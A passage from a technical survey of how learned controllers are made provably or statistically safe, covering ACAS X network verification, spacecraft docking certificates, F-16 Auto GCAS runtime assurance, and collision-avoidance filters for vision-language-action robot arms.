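Bak and Tran's method finds failures well, but its proofs cover a rounded system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine network verification with the kind of hybrid-program proof that produced the ground vehicle's limits. Instead of running the monitor from such a proof in flight, they ask a verifier whether the network could ever fail it:

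the state satisfies the invariant ⇒ the monitor accepts the network's advice

If this holds for every input, the network makes only choices that the original proof covers, so the safety theorem also applies to the network for flights of any length.

The monitor's conditions contain products and squares, because the physics does, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues replace these terms with linear approximations, then check every apparent counterexample against the exact formulas. They also arrange the cases so that the verifier doesn't explore the same inputs repeatedly. For their aircraft example, a naive translation could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while theirs produced about 19,000.

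They applied the method to networks for the vertical version of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend. There are eight networks, each with six layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory determines which one is used. For intruders in level flight, the team proved that two of the networks are safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs that lead to unsafe advice. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The next advisory is to descend at that rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

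The two successful proofs offer little protection on their own, because a change of advisory switches control to another network, which may be one of the unsafe six. The proofs also leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a less thorough search found counterexamples for both networks that had been proved safe when the intruder was climbing or descending. Engineers can still use a complete list of unsafe regions to retrain the network or to assign those regions to a fallback controller. Retraining a network to match its table more closely might not be enough, though, because earlier researchers had shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe in some situations.

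### How large a network can be

How large a network can be checked depends on the property. For safety over unlimited time and the full range of inputs, Teuber and colleagues handled networks with up to 270 hidden units, while earlier work in similar settings had not gone beyond 30. The 2026 competition includes larger networks, but mostly tests much narrower properties.

Eleven teams submitted tools that year, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). ACAS Xu is still one of the test problems. Its networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and the tools get 116 seconds per property, although some of the original checks took days. In another set of problems, tools must show that a controller stays safe starting from any state in a bounded region. Those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters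 and two to six inputs.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems concern small changes to the pixels of a single picture, and its inclusion does not mean that any tool solved them. Transformers, which VLAs are based on, are particularly difficult to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters because their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. The property to prove is that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

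Even networks trained to make such proofs easier can be too hard to verify. In one test of six image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994. For the worst network, it ran out of time on 14% of that network's properties.

The verifiers are also complicated programs that can contain mistakes. Reluplex, for example, uses rounded arithmetic and cannot guarantee that its answers are right. In the competition, a tool that reports a counterexample has to produce it, but a report that a property holds counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and some of the test problems contain hidden counterexamples. An AI coding agent did most of the work on the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months. None of these checks provides the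 assurance of KeYmaera X's small proof-checking core, so a serious safety claim should rest on results from more than one verifier.

VLAs typically have billions of parameters. One with 3 billion is about 230,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network and about 40,000 times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, but they give an idea of how far VLAs are out of reach. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the growth in complexity that made general-purpose robots viable also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

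When a network takes camera images as input, someone has to specify which images the proof should cover, and faster verifiers would not solve that problem. One competition problem, involving a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, handles this by adding a second network in front. This network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has only four inputs to consider, but the proof doesn't cover real images that the generator cannot produce. Bak and Tran's rounding method would work on a network of any size, since it only has to run the network, but it too needs a small number of inputs. Even a 50-by-50-pixel image has 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions when every pixel is rounded to black or white.

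## A spacecraft controller trained together with its proof

Researchers tried to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe after the networks had been trained, and often found near-collisions instead. Another approach is to train the controller together with a certificate of its safety, so that each can be adjusted to fit the other. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number changes in the right way at every step, the controller is safe and reaches its goal, so researchers can prove both without tracing the system's whole path.

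### A number that has to fall

For example, a robot might return to its charging station from up to 10 m away, with each step bringing it at least 0.5 m closer until it arrives. The nearest staircase is 12 m from the station. The certificate V can be the robot's distance to the station. If the robot starts at V = 10, then V is at most 9.5 after one step, 9 after two and 0 after twenty, so the robot arrives within 20 steps. It also never reaches the stairs, because V starts at 10 or less and would have to rise to 12.

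Control theorists call a function that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal a Lyapunov function. A barrier function, or barrier certificate, separates the start states from the unsafe states by a level that the system cannot cross. (Engineers also use barrier functions to limit a robot's actions while it is running.) Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two for systems that move in discrete steps. Write π(x) for the action that the controller chooses in state x, and f(x, π(x)) for the state one step later. The conditions are

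V(x) ≤ β for every start state x
V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β
V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x

with α > β and ε > 0. For the robot, β is 10, α is 12 and ε is 0.5. The first two conditions keep V at or below β until the system reaches the goal, and the third puts every unsafe state above that level. V also needs a lower bound, or it could go on falling for ever without the system arriving anywhere.

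Each condition involves at most one step. A verifier that followed the whole path would need a copy of the network for every step, and the spacecraft in this study typically takes 50 or more steps. The difficulty is finding a suitable V.

### The learner and the verifier

The spacecraft has to dock with another one, which stays at the centre of a two-dimensional map. Its state consists of four numbers, the position and velocity in each direction. It has a mass of 12 kg and thrusters that push with up to 1 newton in each direction. It must reach a square 0.7 m wide around the other craft, and its speed limit depends on its distance d:

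speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·d

with speed in metres per second and d in metres. At 10 m, the limit is about 0.22 m/s.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the networks to dock but did not reliably teach them to obey the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 approaches for each of several network sizes. A network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but obeyed the limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 units docked and obeyed the limit in every run, while one with two layers of 200 units obeyed it in 92%.

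Distance doesn't work as a certificate here, because the craft often flies in spirals. The team therefore trained a second network, with two layers of 30 units, to serve as V. The controller has two layers of 20 units. After some ordinary reinforcement learning for the controller, the procedure is a loop:

1. The learner adjusts both networks together. It adds a penalty for every sampled state that violates a condition, and continues until the total penalty is zero.
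2. Marabou, a network verifier, searches all the states in the region for a violation, including those between the samples.
3. If Marabou finds one, the learner adds that state and some of its neighbours to the training data and starts again.
4. If no violation exists, the loop ends with a controller and a proof.

The loop may never reach the last step, so the team stopped each attempt after 12 hours.

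They also simplified the learning problem with a technique they call filtering. A short rule is usually enough to identify unsafe states and goal states, so a network doesn't have to learn to do this. In the filtered certificate, a small program applies these rules first. It returns −10 for a goal state and 1.2 for an unsafe one, and runs the network only for the rest. Since β is 1 and α is 1.00001, the third condition holds automatically. The verifier still has to show that no step from a state with V ≤ β ends in an unsafe state.

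The team tried five starting squares, from 2 m to 10 m wide, with five attempts at each. Without filtering, only one of the 25 attempts succeeded, on the smallest square. With filtering, all five attempts succeeded on the 4 m square, taking about two hours on average, and two of five succeeded on the 6 m square. None succeeded on the larger squares.

To cover a larger area, the team chained several controllers together. The first docks from a small square around the target. The second only has to reach the region where the first one's certificate guarantees success, and each later controller does the same for the one before it. With five controllers, they covered a square 22 m wide, and all five attempts at the last stage succeeded. The whole chain took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage. The area is still small compared with the original docking problem, in which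 the craft starts up to 150 m away.

The proof also says very little about how long docking takes. The team required V to fall by only ε = 0.0000001 per step. Even if V never dropped below −10 on the way, the guaranteed limit for a single controller would be

(1 + 10) / 0.0000001 = 110 million steps

In practice the craft docks far sooner, but only the simulations show that.

### Methods that failed on the same task

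The researchers developed the docking task as a benchmark with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues report several other attempts to verify it, most of which failed.

Two of the methods track whole sets of states. The first works forwards from the initial states. It computes a set that contains everywhere the craft might be a few steps later, then repeats this from each new set until one lies entirely inside the goal. The team could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. The second method works backwards from the goal and has a similar problem, since it is hard to compute a large enough set of earlier states at each stage.

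A third method divides the states into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the craft can get from some point in the first to some point in the second. If the arrows never form a loop and never lead out of the region, the craft must reach the goal. But the craft may enter a cell at one point while the next arrow starts from a different point, so the diagram contains paths that the craft could not fly. The team kept finding loops even after dividing the cells further, and every cell had a path out of the region.

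They also tried describing the craft by its distance and angle from the target. This made the property they wanted to prove much simpler, but their tools could not handle the resulting equations of motion.

One alternative partly worked. For positions up to 25 m away in each direction, the team proved that within at most 12 steps, either the craft gets closer or its speed falls by some minimum amount. (They measured distance and speed by adding up the components in the two directions.) The craft must eventually get closer, because its speed can't keep falling below zero. This result covers a wider area than the certificates but doesn't prove docking, since a craft that starts to approach might turn back. The team left the rest of the proof to future work.

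Even this result required a different controller. The original had 256 units in each layer and sometimes flew the craft away from the target for many steps before turning round. The team made the network smaller and changed the reward so that the craft would fly more directly. Training a controller to behave simply can therefore help make it verifiable, and a more direct path may also be easier for people to predict.

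### Safe under which assumptions?

The spacecraft controller is provably safe within its model. The model uses a linear approximation of orbital motion, in which the next position and velocity are weighted sums of the current ones and the two thrusts. This makes the model very well suited to a network verifier, but it leaves out the craft's rotation, the fuel it burns, and any delay or fault in the thrusters.

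The model also omits disturbances, and the required margins leave almost no room for them. If V changes by 1 for every metre the craft moves, a disturbance that leaves the craft a ten-millionth of a metre from its predicted position could cancel the fall of 0.0000001 that the proof guarantees. V may fall much faster than that in most states, so the controller could be quite robust, but the proof doesn't establish this.

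The controller also receives its exact position and velocity, whereas a real spacecraft has to estimate them from sensors. A stronger second condition would cover both problems:

V(x) − V(f(x, π(x + e)) + w) ≥ ε

for every estimation error e and every disturbance w up to stated limits. This is the same idea as the error bounds that Teuber and colleagues used for car-following networks. It would give the verifier more variables to consider, and a certificate that satisfies the original condition might fail the new one. Someone would also have to justify the limits on e and w with measurements, and a failed sensor could exceed any reasonable limit.

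### Repairing a certificate without the equations

For many machines nobody has equations accurate enough to verify. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, assume only that they can run the system and observe its states. They start with a controller and a barrier function B that an existing method has trained together. The signs are reversed here, so B should be negative in unsafe states and non-negative in the states the system starts from. Where B is non-negative, it must also satisfy

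(rate of change of B) + B ≥ 0

When B = 2, B may fall by up to 2 per second, but when B = 0.1 it may fall by only 0.1 per second, so it must slow down as it approaches zero. During a run, the monitor estimates the rate from two successive observations and issues a warning if any condition fails. A warning can come well before a collision, or without one. After the run, the learner retrains both networks on the states that caused warnings.

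In the main test, a simulated delivery drone flew through a city among 1,024 others. The original controller stayed out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining it only on states where it had violated safety raised this to 96.61%, and adding the certificate warnings raised it to 99.13%. Over a two-minute flight, the total improvement cuts the time spent in unsafe states from about seven seconds to about one.

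The certificate also improved, but it was still wrong. After the repair, B was non-negative 100% of the time, although the drone was in an unsafe state 0.87% of the time. B must therefore have been non-negative in some unsafe states, where a barrier function has to be negative. The method is a good way to find useful training data, but Yu and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee and that a repaired controller could in principle be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend it for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

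### A guarantee from random trials

Statistical model checking offers a guarantee without analysing the equations or the network. It runs the controller in many randomly chosen scenarios and calculates how often it could still fail. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this into another loop of training and checking. The learner makes random changes to the controller's weights, simulates the results, and moves the weights in the direction that worked better. The checker then tests the controller in new scenarios and adds any in which it fails to the training set. The loop ends when the controller gets through enough new scenarios in a row without failing.

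Curcio and colleagues aim for a failure probability of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. At this higher confidence, the 3/n rule of thumb for trials without an injury becomes about 4.6/n, so roughly 460 trials without a failure would be enough. They require well over 1,000 successful trials in a row. Some extra strictness makes sense, because testing each new candidate creates another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck.

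The required number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method avoids the main obstacle to formal verification. Curcio and colleagues applied the safety part of the method to 25 publicly available controllers for four simulated walking robots, and only six passed. Their own training method produced controllers that passed for all four robots, including a humanoid, while also guaranteeing a minimum level of performance. Training the humanoid controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or an estimated 10,911 hours on one. Standard methods needed roughly 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

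The certificate is too weak to support the paper's claim that its humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. A robot with a 1% failure rate would fall, on average, once in every hundred runs. Showing with the same confidence that a robot falls at most once in a million runs would take about 4.6 million runs without a fall.

Unlike the spacecraft proof, this method can include disturbances by simulating them. Curcio and colleagues added random errors of about 1% to the sensor readings and motor commands, and again obtained controllers that passed. The humanoid's guaranteed performance fell from 12,240 to 10,978 points, and a two-legged walker's fell from 6,482 to 4,722. But the guarantee still covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator, and they have not yet tested the controllers on physical robots.

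## Fighter aircraft that take control from the pilot or the learned controller

Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a system that has saved lives by taking control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target, so a similar system could supervise a neural network. This approach is called runtime assurance: a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and overrides it when safety is at stake. The ModelPlex monitors for the ground vehicle are another example, but the team could not use them on the real MRZR.

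### The automatic recovery

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

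Auto GCAS repeats the following steps throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path would cut into the buffer, it takes control.
4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. It hands control back once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The system predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, rather than the path the pilot is currently flying. A jet diving from 20,000 feet is heading for the ground, but the pilot may have plenty of time to pull up. The system needs to act only when its manoeuvre would soon be too late to prevent a crash.

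For a rough example, take a jet that dives at 45° and 200 m/s and needs one second to roll level. It loses about 140 m of height in that second. Gravity cancels at most 1 g of the 5 g pull, so the path curves upwards at 4 g (39 m/s²) or more. At constant speed, the radius of the curve is at most

(200 m/s)² / (39 m/s²) ≈ 1,030 m

and the jet loses up to 1,030 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 m before it flies level. The recovery therefore has to start about 440 m above flat ground, plus the buffer.

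### Saves and nuisance activations

Pilots would not accept a system that started the recovery much higher, even though that would be more cautious. They often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a nuisance activation, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control, could ruin an attack. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements, after doing no harm and, second, not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

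To find out what counts as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it would still work. The diving jet in the example loses about 210 m in 1.5 seconds, so its recovery should start between 440 m and 650 m above the ground. Any buffer has to fit within that range. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off.

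*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

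Each save is strong evidence, at least when the pilot was unconscious and had little chance of recovering alone. But a list of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary activations, so it can't confirm the 98%.

### Why an untrusted controller can be safe

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) attributes to work published by Sha in 2001. The architecture has four parts: an untrusted primary controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the two controllers. The F-16's primary controller is the human pilot but, as with the ground vehicle, the safety argument does not depend on any assumptions about the primary controller.

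The argument requires a safe set S that is invariant under the backup, which means that the backup never takes the system out of S once it is inside. Let x be the current state, u the action that the primary controller proposes, and F(x, u) the state one step later. The rule is

if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u; otherwise, carry out the backup's action

Suppose the system is in S now. If the monitor accepts u, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the monitor rejects u, the next state is in S because S is invariant under the backup. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the system never leaves S.

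S can be given in advance or found during operation. The mobile robot's braking rule defines an explicit set with a formula worked out beforehand, and checking it takes almost no computing time. For complex systems, an explicit set may be impossible to compute, or so small that the monitor intervenes far too often.

The alternative is to simulate the backup from the proposed next state. If the simulated path avoids harm and ends somewhere the system can remain safely, the state belongs to S. A car can end its path by stopping, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, can circle at a safe height. Auto GCAS uses this approach, which suits changing terrain because the computer only has to check the ground ahead. However, simulation takes more computing power in flight, and the predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer.

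If the monitor checks each proposed escape path by simulation, even the backup that proposes the paths doesn't have to be trustworthy. The monitor stores the last path that passed, and the system follows it if the backup later fails to find a safe one. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a neural network can therefore safely propose the escape paths, as long as the check is reliable.

### Switching or correcting

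A Simplex system replaces the proposed action completely. Another kind of safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe:

choose the safe action u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖²

At 2 m/s with a gap of 0.75 m, the ground vehicle's monitor rejected full acceleration. A switch would brake at 4 m/s², while a minimal correction would allow acceleration of up to about 0.89 m/s², since the vehicle could still stop in time after one control cycle.

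Smaller corrections interfere less and avoid chatter, where a system near the boundary keeps switching between two controllers. But they need more computation and usually a formula, such as a control barrier function, that limits the permitted actions at each moment. A Simplex system can reduce chatter by keeping the backup in charge until a release condition is met, as Auto GCAS does. People also recognise a fixed manoeuvre. Pilots already learn to roll level and pull up, and this familiarity helped them trust Auto GCAS.

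### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for testing. In *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced the first flights in which AI algorithms flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 at close range. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The algorithms started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

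According to The Debrief, DARPA said the agents had to follow aviation safety norms, including rules for avoiding the ground and other aircraft. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two human pilots were also in the cockpit for safety. These accounts do not explain how far the aircraft's safety depended on the agents' training, on software that could override them, or on the pilots.

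The dogfights showed that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace under close supervision. The Air Force claims more broadly that they proved such AI can be used safely in aerospace, but 21 flights are far too few to show that accidents are rare. Even if all 21 had been free of safety problems, the 3/n rule of thumb would allow a true rate of up to about one problem in seven flights. The rule also assumes repeated trials of the same system, but engineers changed this one between flights. By comparison, commercial aviation uses a threshold of about one in a billion flight hours for failures it calls "extremely improbable".

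The agents have since been tested on other tasks and aircraft. In April 2026, the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to make 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School also tested "enhanced safety rules" that month, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. A pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control, according to Taylor's *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (2026).

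In that aircraft, the human is the backup for the software, the reverse of the arrangement in Auto GCAS. This is reasonable in a test programme, but people react slowly. If two aircraft 2,000 feet apart close at 1,200 miles per hour, they meet in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a pilot hardly any time to notice and correct a mistake.

### A standard for the monitor

In April 2024, there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Runtime assurance could help by moving most of the burden of proof from the network to the parts that supervise it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes how to do this as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual process of showing during development that each part is reliable enough. The monitor, the switch and the other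 protective parts still have to meet design-assurance requirements.

The standards body ASTM first published F3269 in 2017. The 2021 edition is still active and allows designs that correct actions as well as those that switch controllers. Its requirements include setting safe boundaries and checking that the protection covers what it should. ASTM standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them, so an aircraft that follows F3269 is not automatically certified. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

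### When the override fails

The Simplex argument assumes that the switch happens in time. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) splits this assumption into two properties to prove. The monitor must check often enough to catch the danger, and the system must then return to a safer state within a fixed time. The diving jet loses another 14 m of height for every tenth of a second that recovery is delayed.

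A monitor's average computing time is a poor guide to its worst case here. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a monitor for a path-following controller that makes a decision every 50 milliseconds. The monitor added 0.0281 milliseconds on average, but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case observed, about 150 times as long. That still fits easily into the 50 milliseconds, but it comes from a preliminary test and isn't a proven upper limit.

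The monitor also needs accurate data on the aircraft's position and orientation. If the inertial navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Other software therefore checks that incoming data are plausible, and Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without Auto GCAS protection.

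Finally, the backup is unsafe in some states. Auto GCAS must not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. The backup cannot protect the aircraft in these states, however good the monitor is. Pulling up can also put the aircraft in the path of another one. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have built a combined system that considers the ground and other aircraft together. Hobbs and colleagues note that an integrated system can find better manoeuvres than separate systems would, but costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

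### Controllers that have to misbehave before they recover

A monitor can also intervene too early. Suppose a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, so that a command to turn left turns it right. An adaptive controller can detect the reversal from how the craft responds, but it may turn the craft the wrong way for a while first. If a monitor takes over at the first sign of a problem and never returns control, the controller has no chance to recover.

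Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found that a monitor of this kind can suppress even a capable controller. In simulation, his adaptive controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that did not take faults into account recovered from none, so handing control to a simple backup could make things worse. His solution is for the monitor to tolerate odd behaviour while the controller adapts, and to intervene if the controller has not recovered by a deadline. With the deadline, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the monitor still caught the cases where it failed to recover.

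Shojaei sets the deadline by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past examples into a threshold with a chosen error rate. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, give the general formula. Sort N past values from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable error rate ε. The threshold is the value in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

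where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For instance, an engineer might simulate 99 successful recoveries and accept that the deadline will cut off 5% of future ones. Then k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, and the deadline is the 95th-shortest recovery time. A new recovery is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it finishes by the deadline is at least 95%.

This works for any distribution of recovery times, but the old and new values must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The fault in space therefore has to be like a random draw from the same pool as the simulated faults. This condition could fail for faults outside the range used in training, where even a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time in Shojaei's results. A deadline calibrated on milder faults would have no guarantee for these faults and might cut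 off many recoveries that only needed more time.

Feldman and colleagues used the method to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. They calibrated their monitor on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, then tested it on 500 others. It missed no more of the unsafe flights than the chosen error rate allowed, but the new flights came from the same simulator, so the test did not show how well the monitor works when a real aircraft behaves differently. The guarantee also covers only missed warnings, so a monitor could satisfy it and still give more false warnings than pilots would tolerate. The number of calibration flights limits how low the error rate can be set. With 50 flights, it cannot go below about 2%, and a rate of one in a million would require 999,999.

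Some methods adjust the threshold as errors occur, which helps when conditions change. But counting errors gives a slight violation the same weight as a disastrous one, so *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) proposes larger adjustments after more severe violations, though these still come only after a violation has occurred.

A deadline also doesn't limit how much damage the controller can do before it expires. A spacecraft far from anything else might be able to tumble for minutes, while a diving F-16 has seconds. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) is stricter, and lets the primary controller leave the region that the backup can protect only if it first demonstrates that doing so is safe. That would suit a controller that can predict how its aircraft will respond. The controller of the spacecraft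 with the reversed actuator can't demonstrate this, because it can't predict which way the spacecraft will turn until it has identified the fault.

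## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models: filtering each motion

VLAs are far too large for the tools that verified small networks for aircraft and spacecraft, but a safety filter can still supervise them. Auto GCAS switches to a fixed manoeuvre. For a robot arm, the obvious fixed manoeuvre is to stop, but an arm that stopped whenever it came near an object would rarely finish a task such as clearing a table. Researchers have instead built filters for VLAs that change each motion only as much as needed to keep the arm away from obstacles. Several come with a theorem that rules out collisions, but all of them have had collisions in simulated tests.

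### Slowing down near an obstacle

These filters rely on control barrier functions. Control theorists write the robot's motion as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, u is the command, f(x) is the motion that happens without any command, and g(x) determines how much difference the command makes. They then choose a function h that is at least 0 on the safe set and negative everywhere else. For collisions, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus a margin. It is a control barrier function if every state has some command that satisfies

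dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α is a positive constant. As with the delivery drone's barrier function, h may fall quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. If h starts at h₀ and every command meets the condition, h is still at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative. A barrier certificate proves that one particular controller is safe, whereas this condition limits whatever controller happens to be in charge.

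The filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a squared quantity under limits that are linear in u. Computers solve small ones in milliseconds or less.

Suppose a gripper is moving straight towards a bottle 0.25 m away, with a margin of 0.05 m and α = 2 per second. Then h = 0.20 m, and h falls at the approach speed v, so the condition becomes

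v ≤ 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 m/s

If the VLA commands 0.7 m/s towards the bottle, the filter reduces it to 0.4 m/s. When the gripper is 0.15 m from the bottle, the limit is 0.2 m/s. The limit applies only to motion towards the bottle, so if the VLA also commands 0.3 m/s sideways, the gripper keeps that sideways speed and can slide past the bottle.

With a larger α, the filter interferes less but the arm must brake harder. At α = 10, the filter would allow 0.7 m/s until h had shrunk to 0.07 m, and the gripper would then have to brake at 7 m/s². At α = 2, braking from the same speed starts at h = 0.35 m and requires only 1.4 m/s². The calculation assumes that the arm reaches the commanded velocity immediately, so it is less accurate the harder the arm has to brake.

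### One obstacle and one ellipsoid

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced a filter of this kind called AEGIS. It prepares for each task in three steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points in space.
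3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points.

A second ellipsoid surrounds the end effector, the hand at the end of the arm. During the task, the filter uses the gap between the two ellipsoids as h and corrects each command. This takes about 0.36 milliseconds, and the VLA needs no retraining.

Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, because obstacles rarely get in the robot's way in the standard LIBERO tasks. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of those tasks, either close to the object the robot has to pick up or directly in the robot's path. This gives 32 scenarios with 50 randomised episodes each, or 1,600 in total. The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. With the filter, it also completed more tasks, 67.5% instead of 57.8%. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then lay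 in front of the target.

### Reading the target from the policy

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, because running the vision-language model at every step would be too slow. If the obstacle then moves, the filter keeps the arm away from the obstacle's old position rather than its new one.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Already Knows* that π0.5 already contains much of the information their filter needed. Like other transformers, π0.5 has many attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. One head puts most weight on the object the robot is about to pick up or put something on. The filter reads this head at every step and treats every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it treats all of them as obstacles.

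Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, but a smaller network still has to find and track the objects, and the whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step. Compared with a version of AEGIS that received the correct obstacle from the simulator, the filter did slightly worse on stationary obstacles and much better on moving ones. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the arm had a collision in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% when the filter kept the obstacle's original position, and 27% with the attention-guided filter.

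### Protecting the whole arm

Both filters protect only the end effector, so the forearm can still knock a glass off the table. A long object in the gripper can also stick out of the ellipsoid. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds.

They start from a three-dimensional map of which parts of the workspace are occupied, and compute h by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

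∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

Here f is a negative function that the designer chooses. The solution, called a Poisson safety function, resembles a rubber sheet that is pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. In one dimension, with obstacles at y = 0 and y = 1 and f = −2, it is

h(y) = y(1 − y)

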